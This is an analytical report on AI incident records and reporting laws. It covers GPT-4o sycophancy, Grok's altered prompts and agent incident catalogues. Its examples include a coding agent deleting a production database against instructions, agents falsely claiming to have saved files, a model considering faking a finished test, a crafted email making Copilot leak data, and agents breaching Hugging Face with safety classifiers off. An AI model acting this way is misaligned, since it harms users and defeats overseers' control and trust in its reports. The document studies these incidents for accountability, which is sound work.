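The date of a conversation also doesn't always show which system produced it. On 24 April and during the rollback, some users had the new version and others the old one. OpenAI usually tries a version on a small number of users first, so a few people had it even earlier. From late Sunday, the new version ran with a different system prompt, so conversations from Saturday and Monday came from the same weights but different prompts. Sorting these cases correctly would require a log of the version and prompt behind each answer.

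Serious harms are hard to study this way because the version was fully in use for only about four days. Suppose a rare injury normally happens an average of four times in four days. If the update doubled the rate, an analyst would expect eight cases, but chance alone would produce eight or more in about one in twenty four-day periods. The analyst would also need incident databases to include every case, which they don't.

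Harm can also occur after the conversations that contributed to it. If someone's delusion deepened during the last weekend of April and led to an injury in June, an analyst using the injury date would attribute the injury to the restored version. That version may also have been sycophantic, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Comparing the two versions therefore measures only how much worse the April version was.

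### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

OpenAI's account describes a fault in behaviour but does not identify anyone it injured. The best-known claims of injury came later, in lawsuits that name GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August (Los Angeles Times, 2025). On 6 November, two legal groups filed seven more suits. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the people concerned had died by suicide. Others had survived what Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two groups, describes as delusional disorders induced by GPT-4o.

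The dates mostly don't support a link between these cases and the April update, though both involve GPT-4o and excessive agreement. The table compares four cases, including that of Michael Lines, whose overdose is recorded in the AI Incident Database.

| Person | Events | Timing relative to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Lines | Overdose on 28 March 2025, which he survived | Four weeks before |
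| Adam Raine | Began using ChatGPT in September 2024 and died in April 2025 | Use began about seven months before |
| Sam Nelson | Died on 31 May 2025 after allegedly following advice on combining drugs | About a month after the rollback |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Killed his mother and himself on 5 August 2025 | More than three months after the rollback |

The law firm Tyson & Mendes is the source for when Raine's use began, and PPC Land (2026) is the source for the details of Nelson's death. Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT in the months before the killings, according to Hagens Berman, the firm suing on behalf of his estate. Some of those hours may have been in the last week of April, but neither that possibility nor the name GPT-4o shows that the withdrawn version affected him.

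The November suits mainly allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, so this allegation doesn't depend on the April 2025 update. If the allegation is right, the fault was there from the beginning and the rollback did not remove it.

The lawyers also use the word "version" more loosely than an engineer would. On 3 February 2026, a judge agreed to have twelve suits managed together (Superior Court of California, *Order re*, 2026). In their memorandum supporting the request, which covered the first eight suits, the lawyers dated the harms to "in or after April 2025" and said the cases involved the same version of the product, by which they meant "ChatGPT 4o". By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to that model in ChatGPT without changing its name, so people who used it for months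 before and after April 2025 probably talked to several versions.

The lawyers wanted the cases coordinated, and the judge could do that without establishing which release of GPT-4o each person had used. California allows a judge to coordinate cases that share a question of fact or law. The memorandum cited an appeals court that had favoured coordinating 600 breast implant cases, even though the implants came from several manufacturers and had different designs.

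Lawyers may later establish which version was involved. They expect to examine terabytes of electronic records, and OpenAI's logs could show which version produced each answer. They also expect protective orders, which can keep evidence out of public view, so the parties might learn the version without the editors of an incident database learning it, much as NHTSA knows which software was running in Tesla's crashes. A family may also have the conversations. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. A transcript can show what ChatGPT wrote, and dates in it would help narrow down the version.

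The cases were still open at the start of December 2026. In August, a San Francisco judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in the coordinated suits, whose defendants now include Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October, including one over Habib's death, and expected them to join the coordinated suits. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April a judge in a separate federal case over Soelberg's suicide refused to wait for the state courts.

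Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The suits cite the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. They also cover poor tax advice, children's data and agents that commit computer crimes. An editor recording one of these suits as a single incident would have trouble choosing one model to list.

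In the AI Incident Database, Lines's overdose and the deaths of Raine and Habib all have the same undated GPT-4o tag. Someone who counts incidents by tag may wrongly attribute all three to the version that OpenAI withdrew, although Lines's overdose came before that version.

### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG published tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear told the researchers how to find and light matches and discussed sexual subjects in detail, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* reported that FoloToy had built the bear on GPT-4o. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies.

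The Kumma bear and Raine's death both involve GPT-4o, just as the invented shop chatbot and pet-care assistant shared Larch 4. An incident record sorted by sector would put the bear with toys and Raine's death with chatbots or mental health.

The connection might still be misleading. Willison describes the GPT-4o in ChatGPT as a custom model, so the bear may have used a different version with different training. FoloToy's own instructions and filters, or the lack of them, could also have affected the bear's answers. Gizmodo reported that Kumma used models from several companies, including GPT-4o. If so, the toy's name and a list of its models would not show which model had talked about matches. FoloToy's logs might, and so might OpenAI's if the request had gone to GPT-4o.

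FoloToy then changed the model behind Kumma. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. An analyst who saw only the bear's name on complaints from before and after the switch might conclude that FoloToy had failed to fix the original problem.

### Grok's changed instructions

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, less than three weeks after the GPT-4o rollback, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) described it doing so even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, knowing the model's version would not have helped anyone find the cause.

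xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which told it to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process for prompts, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). If xAI's explanation is right, an analyst who compared incidents by model version would find the same version before, during and after the episode. A comparison by prompt date would find the cause immediately.

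xAI's statement supplied much the same facts as OpenAI's had: a time, the part of the system that changed and a reversal. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history of changes. Outsiders can look there for a later change in the instructions without waiting for the company to explain itself, provided that xAI posts every prompt it uses. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

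In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed an instruction from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). He was not surprised that Grok could produce such content, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. If he is right, the same instruction might have had a milder effect on a model with different training. To find out, an investigator would need to know both the prompt and the model version.

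## Registers of AI agent failures and an apparent trend with autonomy

An AI agent acts through tools such as a command line or an email account. The damage it can do therefore depends on its model and instructions, as with Grok, and also on how much it may do without asking. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a catalogue that records how independently the AI acted in each event. The AI Incident Database does not have this field among its main fields, so the newer catalogue can be used to test whether adding it reveals a trend.

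### What each record contains

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The curator admitted a record only after retrieving at least one source and copying a sentence from it that established the event. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source and stayed in quarantine. Kumar and colleagues note that a quotation shows that a source made a claim, but not that every detail of the claim is true.

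Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* gives each record a permanent number that will not be reused. AIR-2025-0061, for example, covers a Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. On the registry's website, the company compares these numbers to CVE, the system that gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own identifier.

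When the sources don't support an answer, the curator enters "unknown". If no article mentions a safeguard, the record doesn't imply that there was none. This makes it easy to see how little the public sources contain. For 390 of the 487 records, they don't reveal whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

The fields cover the vendor, the target, the agent's capabilities, its autonomy, what triggered the event and what harm followed. Neither the paper's description of these fields nor the filters on the website include the underlying model or its version. In the Replit case, the vendor field can identify the company that sold the agent but not the model inside it. The AI Incident Database's record of the same event has a tag for "Replit AI agent" but none for a model.

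Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it gains if agents look dangerous. Outsiders can check individual records against the stored quotations, and Kumar and colleagues warn readers against the most alarming interpretation of the data. The labels are harder to check. One curator made or settled all the initial labels, and a second person reviewed them while able to see the curator's answers, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would have agreed.

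### Harm at four levels of autonomy

The paper's main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. It leaves out self-driving cars, attacks on an AI system, and cases where a person acted on an AI's answer. In 81 of the 336 records (24%), someone suffered a real consequence. In the others, harm was only possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

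The curator sorted the agents into four levels of autonomy based on what they did in the event, not on what their makers advertised. An assistant helps with something the user is already doing. An approval-gated copilot needs confirmation before a consequential step. A semi-autonomous agent carries out a task without approval for each command, as Replit's did. A fully autonomous agent keeps running without a person checking each action, like a 2022 bot that chose and published its own posts.

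The share of records with real harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. It would be easy to conclude that full autonomy makes an agent more than six times as dangerous. But these are shares of published records, and events became public by four routes:

- **In the wild:** someone observed an attack, or an attempted one, in real use.
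- **Safety failure:** the agent did something harmful, or nearly did, without an attacker.
- **Responsible disclosure:** a researcher or vendor reported a weakness in a product.
- **Research demonstration:** researchers showed that a failure was possible.

The last two routes rarely involve a victim, because they are meant to find problems before anyone is hurt. For each combination of route and autonomy, the table gives the number of records with real harm out of the total.

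| Route | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All routes | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

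Failures and attacks in real use supply 8% of the records for both assistants and approval-gated copilots, 31% for semi-autonomous agents and 56% for fully autonomous ones. These percentages are close to the shares with real harm, so most of the apparent trend comes from how people found out about the events. Many of the records on assistants came from weaknesses that researchers had published.

A single publisher can have a large effect on the share of records that involve real harm. One independent security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

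### The same mix of routes for every level

One way to remove the effect of the routes is to calculate what each level's share would be if all four levels had the same mix of routes. Kumar and colleagues did not publish this calculation for the 336 records, so the one below is new and uses their counts.

The first step is to find the common mix. Of the 336 records, 56 (16.7%) came from the wild, 38 (11.3%) from safety failures, 164 (48.8%) from responsible disclosure and 78 (23.2%) from research demonstrations. The second step is to take the share with harm within each route. For fully autonomous agents, the shares are 17/17, 13/16, 1/20 and 1/6. The last step is to multiply each share by its route's percentage in the common mix and add the results:

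16.7 × 17/17 + 11.3 × 13/16 + 48.8 × 1/20 + 23.2 × 1/6 ≈ 32%

The same steps for assistants give 16.7 × 2/3 + 11.3 × 4/4 + 48.8 × 1/57 + 23.2 × 0/19, or about 23%. The table compares the results for all four levels with the paper's separate calculation, which covers all 487 records and uses their mix of routes.

| Level of autonomy | Original share, 336 records | New calculation, 336 records | Paper's calculation, 487 records |
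|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Approval-gated | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 22% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 32% | 45% |

The gap between the highest and lowest levels shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10, and the percentages no longer rise steadily with autonomy. The paper's percentages don't rise steadily either. They are higher partly because the first two routes make up 41% of the full catalogue but only 28% of the 336 records.

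Even the remaining differences depend on a few records. The approval-gated level has one record from the wild and one safety failure. If that event in the wild had caused no harm, the level's reweighted share would fall from 28% to 11%. For fully autonomous agents, almost 4 of the 32 points come from one research demonstration, in which outside code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues say that such small cells cannot support firm conclusions.

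The calculation might remove part of a real effect of autonomy, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If an agent needs approval before it deletes a folder, its user may refuse and nobody hears about the mistake, whereas an agent that doesn't need approval deletes the folder and the event enters the registry as a safety failure. Autonomy would then have caused both the harm and the route, and giving every level the same mix of routes would hide part of its effect. To measure that effect, an analyst would need to know how many tasks agents carried out at each level of autonomy, including those where nothing went wrong.

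Autonomy also differs from capability, since a user can leave a weak model unsupervised or make a strong one ask permission for everything. Even a real trend with autonomy would therefore not establish a trend with capability.

### When the model is named

A model field would be subject to the same selection. Suppose security researchers test each release of a hypothetical model, Larch, as soon as it comes out and publish the weaknesses they find. The newest release would have many records without a victim, so its share of records with harm would fall even if it harmed as many people as the previous release.

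METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The list can be filtered by model. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests, two came anonymously from companies, and 24 came from public documents. Thirteen of the public cases concern Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, seven concern Claude Opus 4.7, and one concerns Claude Opus 4.6. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post.

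The models are known because the developer or the tester wrote the account. But a ranking based on the public cases would show Anthropic with far more incidents than any other company, mainly because it described 21 in its own system cards. A developer that published nothing would appear to have none. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

### Reports of scheming on X

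The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, collects events only from public posts on X, which avoids a changing mix of sources. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched these posts for signs of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what users or developers want. They also included behaviour that was either covert or contrary to those wishes, but not both, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

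The researchers began with 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related behaviour was a more likely explanation than ordinary error. Excluding experiments, 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

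To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.77. That is a good result, but slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts. Most of the evidence was modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to a widely used software project, and when a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

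The researchers counted events rather than posts, so 112 posts about one agent's mass deletion of emails became a single incident. They were less strict with Replit, counting five posts as five incidents, although one was a round-up of several agents' failures and two were later reports of events already on the list. The earliest of the five, from October 2025, describes what appears to be the July deletion that Kumar and colleagues numbered AIR-2025-0061. Shared identifiers would have revealed the duplication, but a few repeats among 698 incidents don't explain the trend.

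The Centre's data do include a field for the model, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to list every AI model that a post mentioned or showed, or answer "Unknown". However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues published no counts from this field, and most of their examples give only a name such as Claude, Gemini or Grok. A few also give the version. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files when it hadn't. In another, GPT-5.2 Thinking left all 567 questions of a test blank and then considered ways to fake having finished. Several examples involve OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on a model of the user's choice, so its name doesn't identify the model. The software that removed duplicates also treated every version of Claude as one product.

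### What a fivefold rise can show

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Growing attention could produce such a rise, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two other counts from X. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew about 47% a month. When the researchers held both kinds of post constant, the growth remained statistically significant, but their estimate implies a rate of only about 27% a month. Growing attention therefore accounts for some of the rise but probably not all of it.

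Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no comparable figure for how much people used agents. Between November and March, developers released OpenClaw and new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, many of them designed to work as agents. If people gave agents three times as many tasks at the end of the period as at the start, incidents per task rose to about 1.6 times their starting level, but if they gave them six times as many, incidents per task fell by almost a fifth. The researchers list wider use, more capable models, changes in behaviour and changes in reporting as possible causes, and say their method cannot reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme.

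The quality of the evidence may have changed too. The share of screened posts that scored at least 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. More misbehaviour could explain this, but so could a shift from chatbots to coding agents, whose command logs make convincing screenshots. The researchers also accept that some screenshots may be fake and that many file deletions may have resulted from misunderstood instructions. Their data are good evidence that X users posted far more credible accounts of misbehaving agents, and that this growth outpaced general complaints about AI, but weak evidence that the models themselves had become more likely to scheme.

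Later counts make a simple upward trend less likely. The Centre now runs a continuing Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) presented this as misbehaviour at a "record pace". But July's count is about ten a day, the same rate as in February and early March, and June's rate was roughly half that. If the earlier growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had more than 1,800 incidents. The Observatory may have changed its searches or scoring since the spring, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

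A count by model could help explain why incidents doubled from June to July. In July, two users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files or database. If most of the additional incidents involved that model, investigators would have a good reason to examine it, although they would still need to know how many people had started using it. The News International gives examples instead of counts by model, including an OpenClaw agent that removed another gym member from a waiting list to get its user into a morning class. The OECD's news-based monitor has even less detail, because it covers the whole month's incidents in one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

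## What developers of the most capable models must report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make AI developers report certain incidents. Developers can usually check which model was involved, so the authorities could collect this information, which journalists and users can't supply. Of these laws, only the EU's rules for the most advanced models clearly require the developer to identify the model.

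### Four duties and when they apply

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole European market. These developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to the legal text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show they comply, sets out what the reports should contain. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider sells the finished system, which may contain a model rented from another company.

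California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | EU, Article 55 and the Code | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
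| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Threshold | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same list without the Code's addition | Death or injury after weight theft or loss of control, a catastrophe, or some kinds of deception by a model | Same as California |
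| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Model and version | Model required; the Code's definition of "model" covers the version | Draft template has a section on the system | Neither is a required item | Neither is a required item |
| Who may read the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government | The state's new AI office, which may pass it to other parts of government |
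| What becomes public | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Reports exempt from records requests; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Reports exempt from records requests; yearly anonymised totals from 2028 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Draft guidance and template issued in 2025; Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

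Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

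Article 73 is harder to assess because its reporting form is less settled. In September 2025, the European Commission asked for comments on draft guidance and a draft template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes a template with five sections, one for data about the system. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The deadlines in the table come from *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies.

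In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align Article 73 reporting with the OECD framework. That framework's optional name-and-version field refers to the product, not the model inside it, so the final template could also omit the model's name and version.

### How the Code identifies a model

A developer that follows the Code must report nine kinds of information. Seven belong in the initial report: the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The other two, a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come later. The developer updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

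The Code has no separate item for the version, but its glossary says that "model" means the relevant version or versions "as the context requires". Versions can differ in their fine-tuning, the tools they can use, or their safety measures. A model with its safety filters switched off would be a different version under the Code even if its weights were the same, so a careful report would include some of the settings that public incident records tend to omit.

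The requirement would be easier to check if it had its own field. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes its fields as following the Code's list. A developer might write only "Larch 4" and argue that the context required nothing more, but the AI Office could still ask which version the developer meant. The Office can also request detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safety tests and the systems built on it, so the incident report only needs to identify the right version.

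A developer that lacks some of the required information must say so in the report, so analysts can tell whether a missing version was unknown or left out by mistake. A developer may also include several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. An analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would then undercount harm from the kind of repeated failure that a bad model version might cause.

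The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, not from when the harm happens. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A five-day deadline would have done little to shorten the two months before anyone noticed, and in that time a company could replace the model or delete its logs.

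### The four required items in California and New York

California's list is much shorter. According to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items. A developer could meet these requirements without identifying the model, for example by describing the incident as an injury caused by "one of our models".

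An analyst could use the date to find the version in release notes, but an unreleased model has no release notes. The yes-or-no answer about internal use also doesn't identify which of a company's test versions was running.

Both laws set a minimum, so either state could add boxes for the model and version. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) explicitly allows the state's office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information gathered after an incident. A rule requiring a version identifier would fit that description and would not need new legislation.

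In both states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, according to CounselStack and IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. This provision therefore does not require a company that first named the wrong model to correct its report. Carmakers likewise have no listed duty to update a report that gives the software version as unknown.

New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but these fines don't apply to them.

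### The Hugging Face breach as a reporting case

The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of these rules. The company, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI took responsibility five days later. OpenAI said the agents ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. It had been testing their hacking ability and had turned off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

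This was more than most incident records contain, but it left an important gap. A search for GPT-5.6 Sol would group the breach with the two AI Incident Database records about deleted files, although the agents in the breach ran without the usual classifiers. The second model had no public name, so if OpenAI later sold it under one, outsiders could connect it with the breach only if the company told them.

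In July, Arnold and Llerena still wanted to know how much the systems in the incident differed from those available to the public, and whether OpenAI had trained them to follow instructions without refusing. The answers affect how much we can learn from the incident about ordinary use. A report that named the model but omitted these details might needlessly alarm users of GPT-5.6 Sol or falsely reassure them.

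California did not require a report on the breach. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the news site that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena's analysis, written before the hearing, helps explain the decision. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth has no such requirement but sets several conditions, all of which must hold:

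- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena considered the first two arguable. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, for example, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third seemed hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also object to requiring evidence that a model deceived its developer before the first report is filed, because an investigation should establish whether it did.

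*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no incident of an AI escaping its test environment has clearly met the state threshold. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition when their laws take effect at the start of 2027. A version field would have recorded nothing about these incidents, because no developer would have had to fill in the form.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They do not say what OpenAI told the office about the two models, so it is unclear whether missing model details were part of the reason.

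Lawyers disagree on whether the AI Act required the notification. The Act's definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and Fischer and Presta think this breach arguably fell outside it. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) treats the breach as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The position is clearer for developers that have signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

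The most detailed outside account came from an investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Voluntary access can produce far more detail than California's four items, but the company decides which period and which questions the investigation covers.

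### Federal disclosure and GovAI's proposals

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents, though Congress and the White House have both taken steps toward requiring it. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered a bill introduced on 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. A capability report would complement an incident report because it could help an analyst compare the harm with a measure of what the model can do.

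The White House acted more quickly in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website instead of a practice copy. Hoefer writes that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert federal officials.

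Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This definition fits the Hugging Face breach much better than California's. It would also cover failures that a developer contains before they become public, including some by versions it never releases.

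The practices call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and a reconstruction of what the agents did. An investigator could use these records to identify the model version, its tools and its instructions even if the first report omitted them. But the practices are voluntary, so a count of incidents by model could make the companies that disclose most look worst, as with METR's list.

A mandatory federal system could also change which reports the states receive. Under SB 53, California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require developers to send reports to the state. New York may do the same, but its law requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. A new federal form with a version field could therefore improve New York's data while leaving a gap in California's.

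GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the AI governance think tank published in September 2026, recommends seven changes to state and EU rules. Policymakers should:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents
4. make it easier to establish reliably which agent was responsible
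5. specify what data developers must keep
6. test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early, candid reports
7. make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face breach and many smaller events within scope. The fourth and fifth matter most for model data. An agent's name or account can show who ran it without revealing its model, so attribution rules would need to include the model version to allow comparisons between models. Data-retention rules matter because a version field filled in from memory months later may be wrong, and they would also need to cover the settings.

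### Open models and companies downstream

A reporting duty on developers works best when the developer learns of the incident. Suppose the injured customer tells the hardware chain that Ask Penny recommended the two cleaning products. The chain may know only its software supplier, and the supplier may never tell Larch's developer. The Code's 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to a person's health would start only when the developer learned that its model was involved. In California and New York, one such poisoning would probably fall below the reporting threshold anyway.

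The gap is larger for open-weight models, because the original developer may never learn about harm from a fine-tuned copy. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should extend along the whole chain of companies that modify and deploy a model. It also opposes using the computing power spent on training to decide who must report. A smaller model can still do harm if someone gives it tools and lets it act alone. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

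Existing rules fill part of this gap. Under the Code, developers should tell users and downstream companies how to report an incident, and look for cases in police reports, social media and incident databases. California's Cal OES invites reports from the public as well as developers on the page for its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal. According to CounselStack's text of the law, the state encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but does not require it. None of these rules requires the hardware chain to report the poisoning or ask its supplier for the model version.

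Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found several ways to combine information from different people. In US aviation, air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. In an AI incident, the shop could likewise describe the injury, the supplier could provide the instructions and the model its software requested, and the developer could confirm the version.

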